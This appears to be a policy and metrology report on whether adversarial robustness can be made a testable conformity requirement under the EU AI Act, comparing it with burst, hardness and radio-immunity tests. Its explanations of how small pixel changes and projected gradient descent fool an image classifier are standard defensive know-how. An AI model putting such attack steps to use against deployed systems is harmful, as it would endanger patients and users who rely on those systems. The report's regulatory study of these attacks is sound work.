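# Adversarial robustness as a legally testable conformity requirement

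## What the law requires and what would make it testable

Adversarial robustness is an AI system's ability to keep giving correct outputs when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. Computer scientists have studied it for more than a decade, mostly in image classifiers. In the European Union, it is now also a legal requirement under the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The Act sorts AI systems by risk and applies its strictest rules short of a ban to "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants, judge creditworthiness or form part of a medical device. The provider, meaning the company or public body that develops such a system and sells it under its own name, must make it resistant to attack and show this before selling it.

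For many other regulated products, compliance with this kind of requirement is shown by measurement. For example, a laboratory pulls on the small parts of a toy with a fixed force and records whether they come off, and any other laboratory can repeat the test. No harmonised European standard yet specifies such a test for adversarial robustness, and specialists disagree about whether one could be written.

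### An attack on a small classifier

In a simplified example, a program sorts photographs of moles into "harmless" and "suspicious". Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a brightness value for red, green and blue, so the program receives 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. It computes a score from them and outputs "suspicious" if the score is above zero. An attacker takes a photograph of a suspicious mole and moves each number up or down by at most 8. A doctor comparing the two pictures would notice at most a faint grain, but the program's output changes to "harmless". The altered photograph is an adversarial example, which is an input that someone has changed, often slightly, so that an AI system gives a wrong or unwanted output.

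The attack works because many small changes add up. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of 3,072 inputs, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. The attacker shifts every input by 8/255, or about 0.031, in the direction that lowers the score. The total drop is 0.031 × 0.01 × 3,072, or roughly 0.96, which is enough to flip the classification of a photograph that scored 0.9. Random noise of the same size would typically move the score by only about 0.02, because most of the changes would cancel out. Close to any given input, real neural networks often behave enough like weighted sums for the attack to work. An attacker who has the network's parameters can calculate which way to shift each input, take a small step, recalculate and repeat.

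Not every attacker has the parameters, though. Some can only submit photographs and read the answers, and must find the right changes by trial and error, so it matters how many photographs they can submit. A threat model sets out such assumptions: what an attacker knows, may change and can spend. The part that limits the change is the perturbation budget, written ε when it is a distance. In the mole example ε is 8/255, and the condition is that no single number moves further than that:

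‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255

Here δ is the list of changes, and the double bars with the infinity sign denote the size of the largest one. In another threat model, an attacker might put a sticker on the skin next to the mole, which changes a few dozen pixels completely and leaves the rest alone. A limit on the largest change would exclude this attack from the threat model, so the budget has to limit the area changed instead. A classifier that resists faint grain well can still fail against stickers.

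Robust accuracy and attack success rate both summarise the result of an attack. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 test photographs and the classifier gets 940 right before any attack, an accuracy of 94%. The laboratory then attacks every photograph within the budget. Of the 940, 400 flip to a wrong answer, and the 60 already misclassified stay wrong. Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the system still classifies correctly after the attack, is 540 out of 1,000, or 54%. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the unwanted output. It is 400 out of 940, or about 43%, if only the photographs first classified correctly count as attempts, and 40% if all 1,000 count. It can change again if the attacker gets ten tries at each photograph and every try counts. A law that mentioned "the attack success rate" without saying how to count it would leave the provider to choose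 among these figures, none of which is dishonest.

Written as a formula, robust accuracy shows a deeper difficulty:

robust accuracy = (number of test inputs x for which f(A(x)) = y) ÷ n

where f is the classifier, y the correct answer, n the number of test inputs and A the attack. The attack is part of the formula. A weaker attack flips fewer photographs and so produces a higher figure for exactly the same classifier.

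Researchers also report the gap between accuracy on untouched inputs and accuracy on altered ones, instead of the second figure alone. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, describe this as the typical approach, with a smaller gap indicating better robustness. They warn that a model may look more robust under some accuracy metrics than under others. The gap can also mislead. The mole classifier's accuracy drops 40 points, from 94% to 54%. A classifier that drops from 60% to 50% has a smaller gap but gets fewer of the attacked photographs right.

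### How EU product law works

The AI Act follows a scheme that the EU has long used for toys, machinery and medical devices. Legislators write only the essential requirements, which are general duties about the result, such as that the product must be safe, accurate or secure. The technical detail goes into standards. For AI, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, writes most of these standards at the request of the European Commission. Once the Commission cites a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard. Providers who follow it then get a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must start by assuming that the system meets the law.

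The European Commission's revised request to the standards bodies limits that presumption to the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, and only to the extent that the standard covers them. A harmonised standard on record-keeping therefore does not help a provider who needs to show resistance to attack. Following a standard is also voluntary, but a provider who shows conformity by other means has to persuade the authorities that those means are good enough.

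The provider shows all this in a procedure called conformity assessment. For most of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including hiring, credit and education, the provider carries out the assessment alone, then signs a declaration and affixes the CE marking. Providers of biometric systems may assess their own systems only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or substitute specifications from the Commission. Otherwise they need a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for the task. AI that is part of a product covered by the laws in Annex I generally goes through the assessment the product already needs. For a medical device such as the mole classifier, this usually involves a notified body.

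After a system is sold, market surveillance authorities in each member state can ask for the provider's documentation, have the system tested and order the provider to correct or withdraw it. So a test result in the provider's own file may have to hold up again, perhaps years later, when an authority with no interest in a favourable outcome sends the system to a different laboratory.

### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

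Article 15 of the AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems that reach an "appropriate level" of all three and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, but it gives no figure or metric. Nolte and colleagues point out that the Act does not define "lifecycle" or "consistently" either. They suggest that low variance in a metric over time could count as consistency, but how low would depend on the context. This matters for systems that change after release. If the provider of the mole classifier retrains it in its second year, the 54% from before the sale applies only to the earlier version.

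Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage, "as appropriate", the development of benchmarks and measurement methodologies, and to work with "metrology and benchmarking authorities" on them. Metrology is the science of measurement, and metrology institutes maintain a country's reference for units such as the metre and the kilogram. The paragraph mentions accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", but not cybersecurity.

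Paragraph 3 requires the provider to declare the system's levels of accuracy and the metrics behind them in the instructions for use. It does not require the same for robustness or cybersecurity. Under Article 13, the instructions must describe the level of robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider tested the system, but the article mentions metrics only for accuracy. A buyer of the mole classifier can therefore expect to read "94%" and a description of the security testing, without a figure such as the 54%.

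Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" against accidental "errors, faults or inconsistencies" within the system or its surroundings. Providers must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this, which may include backups. Systems that keep learning after sale also need protection against feedback loops, in which biased outputs return as inputs and distort later results.

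Paragraph 5 is the first to cover attackers. It requires high-risk systems to be "resilient" against unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. It also names AI-specific weaknesses that technical solutions must address "where appropriate", including data poisoning (tampering with the data a system learns from), model poisoning (tampering with ready-made components used in training), confidentiality attacks, "model flaws" and adversarial examples.

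The Act treats what computer scientists call adversarial robustness as cybersecurity. The mole classifier's failure falls under paragraph 4 if a smudged lens causes it and under paragraph 5 if someone deliberately alters the pixels, even when the program and the wrong answer are the same. Nolte and colleagues trace this split to the Commission's 2021 draft of the Act. The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, on which the Act builds, had placed resistance to attack under "technical robustness", and the Commission's 2020 white paper still did not separate robustness from cybersecurity. Recital 27, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, keeps the older usage and includes resistance to attempts to alter a system's performance in "technical robustness".

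The split matters for measurement because the one paragraph that involves the metrology institutes does not clearly cover adversarial examples. One can argue that it covers them, since robust accuracy is an accuracy figure and "any other relevant performance metrics" is a broad phrase. But paragraph 2 names only two of the three properties in paragraph 1, which is unlikely to be an accident. The safest reading is probably that the Commission may promote a measurement method for adversarial robustness but has no clear duty to do so.

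Under Article 42(2), a system is also presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirement in Article 15 if it has a certificate from a scheme under the EU's earlier Cybersecurity Act, to the extent that the certificate covers that requirement. Nolte and colleagues note that the Cybersecurity Act defines cybersecurity more broadly than the AI Act does and includes accidental causes. Certification does not remove the measurement problem, because a scheme that covered adversarial examples would still need some way of testing for them.

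Article 15 applies to the whole system, but research papers mostly measure the model alone. For the mole classifier, the system might include the camera, a filter that rejects odd-looking files, and the doctor's screen. These surroundings affect how serious a model's weakness is. A robust accuracy of 54% is alarming if strangers can upload photographs over the internet, but much less so if the only images come from a sealed camera in a clinic. Nolte and colleagues read Article 15 as calling for each component to be assessed and the results combined, but there is no agreed rule for combining them.

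### Three wordings for the required level

Article 15 uses three terms for the level of resistance a provider must ensure: "appropriate" in paragraph 1, "as resilient as possible" in paragraph 4 and "resilient" in paragraph 5. Nolte and colleagues treat "appropriate" as the general principle, which the later paragraphs make more specific. They read the duty concerning accidents (paragraph 4) as stricter than the duty concerning attacks (paragraph 5). They argue that providers can largely control faults, whereas attackers keep adapting and nobody can anticipate every attack.

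The wording alone could also support the opposite reading. "Shall be resilient" sounds like a fixed threshold, while "as possible" excuses a provider who has done everything feasible and still falls short. The next sentence of paragraph 5 favours Nolte and colleagues' reading, because it requires solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks" and so lowers the standard for attacks to a proportionate one.

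The supposedly weaker wording is easier for a laboratory to test, though. A tester needs only a threshold to check whether a system is resilient, but would have to know how well the best feasible system would have done to check whether it is as resilient as possible. The Act does not set that threshold. Article 8 refers to the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art", and Article 9 allows some risk to remain as long as it is acceptable. The right threshold may therefore differ between a mole classifier and a program that ranks job applicants, and it can rise for both as defences improve.

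### The Commission's request and the state of the standards

The standards are meant to fill in such details. The Commission sent its first request to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, and Nolte and colleagues note that it lists robustness and cybersecurity as separate items, much as Article 15 separates them. Under robustness, the Commission asked for specifications that address feedback loops and sources of error, faults and inconsistencies. Under cybersecurity, it asked for organisational and technical solutions against attackers, including those who use adversarial examples. The Commission asked for tools and metrics to measure accuracy, where justified, but for cybersecurity it asked for solutions, which a provider can adopt without anyone measuring how well they work.

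The standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025. According to a European Parliament Research briefing, *AI Act* (2025, updated 21 October 2026), they also missed a later deadline set in the revised request of June 2025. The delay led to a change in the law. On 24 July 2026 the Official Journal of the European Union published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act. Its preamble cites the late standards as one reason why compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. Article 15 now applies to the high-risk uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in the products covered by Annex I from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

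CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents EN 18286 as the first standard in support of the Act. It sets out a quality management system, meaning the internal procedures a provider uses to keep its work in order. Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026 and its citation in the Official Journal to 14 October 2026. A provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the Act's requirements for those procedures, but the presumption doesn't cover whether its classifier resists an attack. In the October briefing, European Parliament Research describes all the other standards for high-risk systems as still under development.

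The standard that matters most for adversarial examples is the draft cybersecurity standard prEN 18282. According to its CEN-CENELEC catalogue entry, the draft went out for public enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies vote and comment, on 7 May 2026, and publication is planned for 12 January 2027. It covers adversarial examples and includes a clause on adversarial testing. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional rule that may speed up publication: an AI standard that does well at the enquiry can skip the final vote, and any comments are then held for the next version. If the committee uses this rule for prEN 18282, objections to its testing clause will not affect the first edition.

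The standards for robustness and accuracy are much further behind. In July 2026, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, showed three parts of the planned "trustworthiness framework", prEN 18229: logging, transparency and human oversight. *AI trustworthiness framework*, the project page for part 5 (robustness) from the German standards institute, DIN, gives a starting date of 4 August 2026. DIN's page for part 4 (accuracy) gives the same date, and neither page lists a draft. The data sheet does list ISO/IEC 24029, an international series on assessing the robustness of neural networks, among the published standards, but an international standard gives no presumption of conformity unless European bodies adopt it and the Commission cites it.

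The timetable is tight, especially for robustness. EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to citation. At that pace, a cybersecurity standard published in January 2027 would have legal effect by about April, well before the deadline of 2 December 2027. But EN 18286 went to enquiry in late 2025 and took close to a year from then to citation, so a robustness standard on the same path would need a finished draft around the end of 2026 to meet the deadline. If a standard comes late, the requirement will still apply, and each provider will have to choose its own evidence to show that it complies. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, also called for more openness about how the standards are developed, in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

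### Four conditions for a testable requirement

Practice with certified products suggests that a standard would have to contain four things before a laboratory could test adversarial robustness the way it tests other regulated properties.

- **A defined quantity.** "Resists adversarial examples" is not yet something one can measure. "The share of these 1,000 photographs that the complete system classifies correctly when no brightness value moves by more than 8 units" comes closer, although it still leaves open who is attacking, with what knowledge and how many attempts. Metrologists call the quantity they intend to measure the measurand.
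- **A reference method.** Since the attack is part of the formula for robust accuracy, the standard would have to fix it in every detail: the algorithm, the number of steps, the starting points, perhaps even the software version. Such an attack is called a reference attack here.
- **A stated uncertainty.** With 1,000 photographs, the luck of the draw alone puts about three percentage points on either side of the 54%. That margin does not include the chance that a better attack would have flipped more of them.
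- **Reproducibility.** A second laboratory, with its own staff and computers, must get the same result to within the stated uncertainty.

A dispute would depend on the last condition. Suppose the provider of the mole classifier reports 54%, the limit is 50%, and a market surveillance authority's laboratory gets 41%. The provider may have sold a worse system than it tested, or the authority's laboratory may have run a stronger attack. Unless the two laboratories can show that they get the same figure when they test the same system, a court has no good way to tell which.

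## How certified products are measured

Laboratories that test physical products have an established way of handling disputes like the one over the mole classifier. They report a number with a margin around it and apply a rule that turns both into a pass or a fail. The general guide is JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), known as the GUM, from a joint committee of international measurement and standards bodies. The International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) also publishes the GUM's companion on pass-or-fail decisions, JCGM 106, as *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012). The laboratories work to ISO/IEC 17025. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), from Britain's accreditation body, UKAS, describes that standard as the basis for accrediting laboratories internationally, that is, formally recognising that they are competent and can produce valid results.

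### Building an uncertainty budget

One of OIML's examples is a metal soft-drinks can that must withstand at least 490 kilopascals (kPa), nearly five times atmospheric pressure. The laboratory pumps water into the can until it bursts, and reads the pressure from a gauge.

Before testing a product, the laboratory has to define the measurand, which is the quantity to be measured. JCGM gives the example of a steel bar about a metre long. "The length of the bar" is a sufficient definition for measuring to the nearest millimetre, but measuring to the nearest thousandth of a millimetre requires specifying the temperature, because steel expands as it warms. Similarly, the definition of a can's "bursting strength" may need to specify the water temperature and how fast the pressure rises. If the definition leaves these open, two careful laboratories can get different results without either making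 a mistake. JCGM counts an incomplete definition as a separate source of uncertainty.

ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to check that it can carry out a standard method properly before using it. A laboratory that devises its own method must validate it, which means showing by experiment that the method suits its purpose.

The laboratory then lists everything that could make the reading wrong, such as an inexact gauge, an unrepresentative sample or an approximation in the method. It corrects for any known systematic effect, such as a gauge that always reads 2 kPa too high, and estimates a standard uncertainty for each remaining source. A standard uncertainty is the typical size of an error, expressed as a standard deviation. JCGM allows the laboratory to estimate it either from the scatter of repeated readings or from other information, such as the gauge's calibration certificate.

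The finished list is called an uncertainty budget. Suppose that the gauge contributes 7 kPa, the scatter of readings 4 kPa and the speed of pumping 3 kPa. If the three sources are independent, the laboratory squares them, adds the squares and takes the root:

u = √(7² + 4² + 3²) = √74 ≈ 8.6 kPa

This is less than the sum of 14 kPa because independent errors rarely all point in the same direction. Random noise barely changes the mole classifier's score for the same reason. Squaring also gives the largest source disproportionate weight. Eliminating the pumping error would reduce the total only to 8.1 kPa, while halving the gauge's error would reduce it to 6.1 kPa. When sources are linked, for example because two instruments share a faulty reference, the formula needs extra terms.

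Finally, the laboratory multiplies the standard uncertainty by a coverage factor, usually 2, to get the expanded uncertainty, U. In OIML's example the can bursts at 509.7 kPa with a standard uncertainty of 8.6 kPa, so the laboratory would report 509.7 ± 17.2 kPa. If the errors follow a normal distribution, an interval of this width contains the true value about 95% of the time.

An uncertainty budget can include only recognised sources of error, and JCGM acknowledges that an unrecognised systematic effect adds to the error without appearing in the stated uncertainty. This gap is tolerable for a burst test that laboratories have used for decades, but it is more serious for a test of resistance to attack, because a stronger attack that nobody has yet tried is an unrecognised effect.

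### Deciding near the limit

A decision rule sets how a laboratory accounts for measurement uncertainty when it compares a result with a limit. Under the simplest rule, simple acceptance, the can passes if the reading is 490 kPa or more. For the reading of 509.7 kPa, OIML calculates a 99% probability that the can met the requirement before it burst. With a reading of exactly 490 kPa, the can would still pass, even though the probability that it was too weak would be 50%.

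A guard band moves the pass mark away from the legal limit. The band is often as wide as the expanded uncertainty, which here raises the pass mark to 507.2 kPa. According to OIML, a can that passes then has at most a 2.3% probability of being too weak.

Both rules can produce two kinds of mistake: false acceptance, where a bad product passes, and false rejection, where a good one fails. Take one can with a true strength of 485 kPa, slightly too weak, and another with a true strength of 500 kPa, which is strong enough. With a standard uncertainty of 8.6 kPa, the chances of a wrong verdict are:

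| True strength | Mistake | Simple acceptance (pass at 490) | With guard band (pass at 507.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 485 kPa | False acceptance | 28% | 0.5% |
| 500 kPa | False rejection | 12% | 80% |

The guard band almost eliminates the mistake of passing a can that is weaker than the law requires, but it also fails most cans that are only slightly stronger. The manufacturer can make stronger cans or pay for better measurement. With the improved gauge, the pass mark would drop to 502.2 kPa, and the 500 kPa can would fail 64% of the time instead of 80%.

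OIML treats the choice between these risks as a business or policy decision because it depends on the consequences of each mistake. Sometimes the guard band belongs on the other side of the limit. In another OIML example, police use a radar with a standard uncertainty of 2% on a road with a limit of 100 km/h. To be 99.9% certain that a driver was speeding, they should issue a ticket only if the radar reads about 107 km/h or more. A market surveillance authority that wants to order a product off the market is in a similar position, since it has to show that the product breaks the law.

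ISO/IEC 17025 does not prescribe a particular decision rule. According to ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), it requires the laboratory to define the rule clearly, agree it with the customer unless the product standard already contains one, and name it in the report. ILAC expects the rule to be settled before testing, because the same reading can pass under one rule and fail under another. The guidelines list guard bands from zero, where the risk of false acceptance is up to 50%, to three times the expanded uncertainty, where the risk is below one in a million. A laboratory can also use four verdicts instead of two, adding "conditional pass" and "conditional fail" for results too close to the limit for a definite verdict. According to BIPM's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*, a new organisation of that name took over ILAC's role as the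 international association of accreditation bodies on 1 January 2026.

These rules would not settle the dispute over the mole classifier. With 1,000 photographs and a limit of 50%, random sampling gives an expanded uncertainty of about 3.2 percentage points. With a guard band of that width, the provider would need at least 53.2% to prove that the classifier passes, and the authority would need 46.8% or less to prove that it fails. The provider measured 54% and the authority measured 41%, so each appears to have proved its case. Most likely, the uncertainty budget omits the largest source of uncertainty, which is the difference between the two attacks.

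### Agreement within and between laboratories

Comparing results can reveal a missing source. ISO 5725, the international standard on the accuracy of test methods, distinguishes two kinds of agreement. Repeatability is how closely results agree when the same operator repeats a method on identical items, in one laboratory, with the same equipment and within a short time. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when different laboratories apply the same method to identical items with their own staff and equipment.

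An interlaboratory comparison, in which several laboratories test the same thing, gives figures for both. Suppose that ten laboratories each burst several cans from one batch. Within a laboratory the results scatter with a standard deviation of 6 kPa, and the laboratories' own averages differ from each other with a standard deviation of 8 kPa. The reproducibility standard deviation combines the two:

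s_R = √(6² + 8²) = 10 kPa

ISO 5725 multiplies each standard deviation by about 2.8 to get a limit. In 95% of cases, two results from one laboratory should differ by no more than 17 kPa, and two results from different laboratories by no more than 28 kPa. A difference of 25 kPa would therefore be a warning sign if both results came from one laboratory, but not if they came from two. If laboratories' results differ by much more than their uncertainty budgets imply, at least one of the budgets is probably incomplete.

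The oil trade writes such figures into its contracts and specifications. The draft of ISO 4259-2, a standard for petroleum products, links the limits in a fuel specification to the precision of the test method. It has separate rules for the supplier and the recipient of a batch, and a procedure for disputes between them.

A classifier is easier to test than a can in one respect, because every laboratory can receive an exact copy and attack it as often as it likes. Cans from the same batch differ slightly, and a can that has burst cannot be tested again. If laboratories get different results for the same classifier, the difference must therefore come from the test itself.

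### Quantities defined by a procedure

Some widely used quantities exist only as the result of a test, whereas a can has a bursting pressure whether or not anyone measures it. In the Rockwell C hardness test, a machine presses a diamond cone into a piece of steel with a light load, then a heavy one, then the light one again. A fixed formula converts the extra depth of the dent into a hardness number. To find the octane number of petrol, testers burn it in a standard engine and compare its tendency to knock with that of blends of two reference liquids. The engine test has two versions, run under different conditions, and the same petrol may correctly score 95 on one and 85 on the other.

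Metrologists use the term "method-defined measurand" for a quantity that is defined by the procedure used to measure it. Under the ISO 17034 definition used by CCQM (2019), an international committee on measurement in chemistry and biology, the procedure must be documented and widely accepted, and only results from the same procedure are comparable. The committee's examples include pH, the impact toughness of materials and the lead that can be extracted from soil.

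Bias normally means a systematic gap between a method's results and the true value. For a method-defined measurand, the true value is whatever the procedure gives when someone carries it out perfectly, so the method has zero bias by definition. A particular laboratory can still be biased, for example because its diamond has worn down. LabRulez's *Treatment of an observed bias*, a summary of guidance for analytical chemists, makes the same distinction and says that laboratories still have to consider their own bias.

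Defining a quantity by the operation that measures it can also remove ambiguity. *On the measurand definition* (Mari, 2006) discusses the diameter of a hole drilled in metal. No real hole is perfectly round, so at high accuracy "the diameter" could mean several things. On a strictly operational view, the diameter is whatever the prescribed operation gives, so the ambiguity disappears.

Robust accuracy could work the same way. If a standard fixed the photographs, the perturbation budget and the attack, the mole classifier's 54% would be correct by definition, and a stronger attack would measure a different quantity. But the figure would then describe resistance only to that attack. Hardness is useful to engineers because experience has shown how it relates to wear and strength. A robustness figure would need similar evidence before a regulator could rely on it.

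CCQM's criteria require that laboratories have agreed on a reference procedure internationally and that it stay stable over time. The committee rejected moisture in grain because national oven methods vary widely, and protein in blood measured by a common antibody test because results differ between manufacturers' kits. When a quantity fails the criteria, CCQM recommends defining a narrower one. For example, "total protein" in food becomes "amount of nitrogen", which is what the test detects. By the same logic, a standard might have to replace "robustness" with "accuracy under this version of this attack".

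### Classifications as nominal properties

The mole classifier outputs a word, but the usual guides to uncertainty deal with numbers. *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (Bilson, Cox and colleagues, 2025) explains this problem and proposes a way to extend the guides. The paper is mostly by researchers at the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's metrology institute.

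The international vocabulary of metrology, or VIM, calls a property without magnitude, such as a blood group, a nominal property. Two people can have the same blood group, but blood groups have no order or average, so a standard deviation makes no sense for them. The third edition of the VIM states that measurement "does not apply to nominal properties" and refers to their "examination" instead. The GUM covers only quantities. JCGM 106 does cover pass-or-fail classification, but only by comparing a measured quantity with a limit. Bilson and colleagues point out that this approach leaves out the uncertainty that comes from training a model on data.

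Metrologists disagree about whether "measurement" should include classification. Bilson and colleagues cite publications from the American and New Zealand institutes that use the term to include classification. JCGM (2023) added a chapter on nominal properties to its draft of the fourth edition of the VIM.

Under the NPL framework, a classifier should give a probability for every class instead of a single answer. For a mole it might return 90% "suspicious" and 10% "harmless". A summary statistic then condenses the probabilities into one figure for the uncertainty. Bilson and colleagues compare several, of which the most common is information entropy, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

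H = −Σ pₖ log_K pₖ

K is the number of classes, and pₖ is the probability the classifier gives to class k. If the classifier gives one class 100%, H is 0. A 50–50 split gives 1, and the 90–10 split gives about 0.47. Such a figure should reflect five sources of uncertainty: the training data, overlap between the classes, the choice of model, the model's parameters and the new input.

None of the five is an attacker. A successful attack can push the mole classifier to 99% "harmless" for a suspicious mole, and the entropy would then be about 0.08, which indicates high confidence. The framework also has a different purpose from a conformity test under Article 15, which examines the classifier itself. *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology* (Adel, Bilson and colleagues, 2024) describes a machine-learning model as acting as a measurement model, which converts readings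 into a result. On that view, the classifier is part of the equipment used to examine the mole.

Robust accuracy avoids part of the difficulty. Each verdict on a photograph is nominal, but the share of correct verdicts is a number, so ordinary statistics can give it a margin of error. The measured share still depends on the photographs being labelled correctly. If doctors mislabelled 20 of the 1,000 moles, it could be off by up to two percentage points even without an attack.

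### Radio interference

Electromagnetic compatibility tests are probably the closest that tests in EU product law come to what Article 15 requires. Electrical equipment must keep working when other devices transmit radio waves nearby, and it must not emit so much that it disturbs them. As with AI, the law sets out only the essential requirements, and harmonised standards contain the tests.

IEC 61000-4-3 sets out the basic method for testing immunity to radio fields. In a shielded room without the product, the laboratory measures the field at 16 points on a square of 1.5 by 1.5 metres and adjusts the transmitter until the field at 12 or more points is between one and two times the required strength. It records the settings for each frequency, then puts the product in place and reuses them. Starting at 80 megahertz, it raises the frequency in steps of at most 1% and waits at each step long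 enough for the product to react. It does this for each side of the product and for both orientations of the waves. Typical strengths are 3 volts per metre for household equipment and 10 for industrial equipment. The laboratory decides whether the product has malfunctioned using criteria from the standard for that type of product and from the manufacturer's specification.

The outcome, "kept working" or "malfunctioned", is a nominal property, which means it has no magnitude. The test therefore measures the stress applied to the product instead of the product's response. The applied field has a unit, a calibration and an uncertainty, and the laboratory only has to observe whether the product keeps working.

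Emission tests do measure the product, and a second standard, CISPR 16-4-2, limits the effect of differences between laboratories. It gives a reference value for the expanded uncertainty of each type of measurement. The value for emissions through the air between 30 megahertz and 1 gigahertz is 6.3 decibels, roughly a factor of two in field strength. A laboratory compares its reading directly with the limit unless its own uncertainty exceeds the reference value, in which case it must first add the excess to the reading. For example, if a laboratory's uncertainty is 7.3 decibels and the limit is 37, a reading of 36.5 counts as 37.5 and the product fails.

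This is simple acceptance with a cap on uncertainty, and ILAC gives similar examples from other fields. The error of masses used to check a weighing instrument may not exceed a third of the error allowed for the instrument. Anti-doping laboratories all use the same guard band, whatever their own uncertainty. In each case the regulator wants the verdict to depend on the product and not on the choice of laboratory. Some electrical laboratories go further and use what OIML calls the "accuracy method". They control their instruments, surroundings, procedures and staff tightly enough to treat the remaining uncertainty as negligible, so they never calculate it.

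A standard for AI could likewise cap the uncertainty of a robustness test, set different levels for different settings and define in advance what counts as a failure. It could also require a laboratory to first reproduce a known result by running its attack on a reference classifier, much as the radio laboratory checks its field in an empty room. A factor of two is a wide margin, so the example suggests that a legal test can work despite large uncertainty if everyone agrees on how to treat it.

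Someone would have to maintain the reference classifiers and data. In *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning*, NPL offers standard data sets and methods for evaluating AI systems. But it considers ongoing conformity assessment of AI probably outside the remit of national metrology institutes, and would leave that to regulators and specialised organisations.

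The main difference is that a radio field does not adapt to the product. Testing from 80 megahertz to 1 gigahertz in 1% steps covers about 250 frequencies. With four sides and two orientations, that is about 2,000 exposures, and a laboratory can run them all. For the mole photograph, moving each of the 3,072 values up or down by the full amount allows 2³⁰⁷² combinations, a number with 925 digits. No laboratory can try them all, so an attack has to search, guided by the classifier's parameters or outputs.

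That leaves a laboratory two ways to copy the radio test. It could use the same altered photographs for every product, calibrating them in advance as it does the radio field. But changes computed for one classifier often work less well on another, so the test would probably be too easy. Or it could use the same algorithm to compute new changes for each classifier. The stress would then differ from product to product, and a provider could improve its result by making effective changes harder for the algorithm to find, without making the classifier safer.

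## The view that a fixed reference attack is enough

Supporters of a fixed reference attack would use the same algorithm for every product and let it compute new changes to the test photographs for each classifier. A standard would specify every detail of the attack, including the software version, as well as the photographs and the perturbation budget. Robust accuracy would then be defined by its measurement procedure, as Rockwell hardness is, and any competent laboratory could measure it.

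This would help most in a dispute like the one over the mole classifier. If both laboratories must run the same attack on the same photographs, a gap like the one between 54% and 41% means one of them made a mistake or they tested different classifiers. An expert can check for both by comparing the files and running the test again. Providers would also benefit, because they could run a published program before the sale and see whether the result is high enough, whereas they cannot show that a system resists every attack someone might invent.

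A classifier that resists the reference attack may still fail against another one. Supporters can reply that engineers use hardness tests even though those don't detect every way steel can fail either. The regulator can set the limit higher to allow for stronger attacks, and Article 9 of the AI Act still requires the provider to manage risks that the test misses.

Several groups hold parts of this view, though most did not start from EU law. Academic researchers built AutoAttack, the closest thing to a reference attack, to compare defences fairly. A public leaderboard, RobustBench, uses it to rank classifiers. According to ecosyste.ms' *robustbench*, a copy of the leaderboard's documentation, the maintainers hold that one can mostly estimate robustness accurately without a new attack for each defence, as long as the benchmark restricts which models it admits.

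NPL, a metrology institute, makes a more general case for internationally agreed methods and metrics for assessing AI systems, and it sees metrology institutes' independence from the industry as an advantage. It also plans an on-demand service to provide confidence in specific aspects of AI systems. However, NPL does not propose a particular attack in its position paper, and it concedes that the thoroughness of metrology can make rapid development difficult.

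*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) presents software that includes more than 50 attacks and maps its results to the AI Act. Such a mapping gives no presumption of conformity. Talluri also lists the reliability of fixed attack suites as an unresolved dispute, because new attacks can reverse the ranking of defences.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Flammarion and colleagues, 2020) defines robust accuracy as the share of inputs that a classifier gets right under every allowed change. Computing this exactly is generally infeasible, so the paper treats the result of an attack as an upper bound. If a classifier scores 54% under attack, its true robust accuracy is at most 54% and may be much lower. A standard would need a different, method-defined claim, which is only that the classifier scored 54% under the reference attack. This claim is more modest, but a laboratory can establish it.

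### Projected gradient descent

Most reference attacks build on projected gradient descent (PGD), which needs access to the classifier's parameters. The attacker first chooses a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. For a suspicious mole, the loss is about 0.1 if the mole classifier gives "suspicious" a probability of 90%, and about 2.3 if it gives 10%.

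The attack then repeats one update many times:

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = P( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + η · sign(∇L(x⁽ᵏ⁾)) )

Here x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the photograph after k steps and L is the loss. The gradient, ∇L, shows whether raising each of the photograph's 3,072 numbers would raise the loss, and by how much. When the limit is on the largest change to any number, the attack uses only the gradient's sign. The step size, η, sets how far each number moves. The projection, P, returns any number outside the allowed range to the nearest edge of that range.

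If a brightness value starts at 100 and the budget is 8, it must stay between 92 and 108. With a step size of 2 and a gradient that stays positive, the value goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The next step would take it to 110, but the projection brings it back to 108. In a real network, the gradient can change sign along the way because it also depends on all the other values, so the attack recalculates it at every step.

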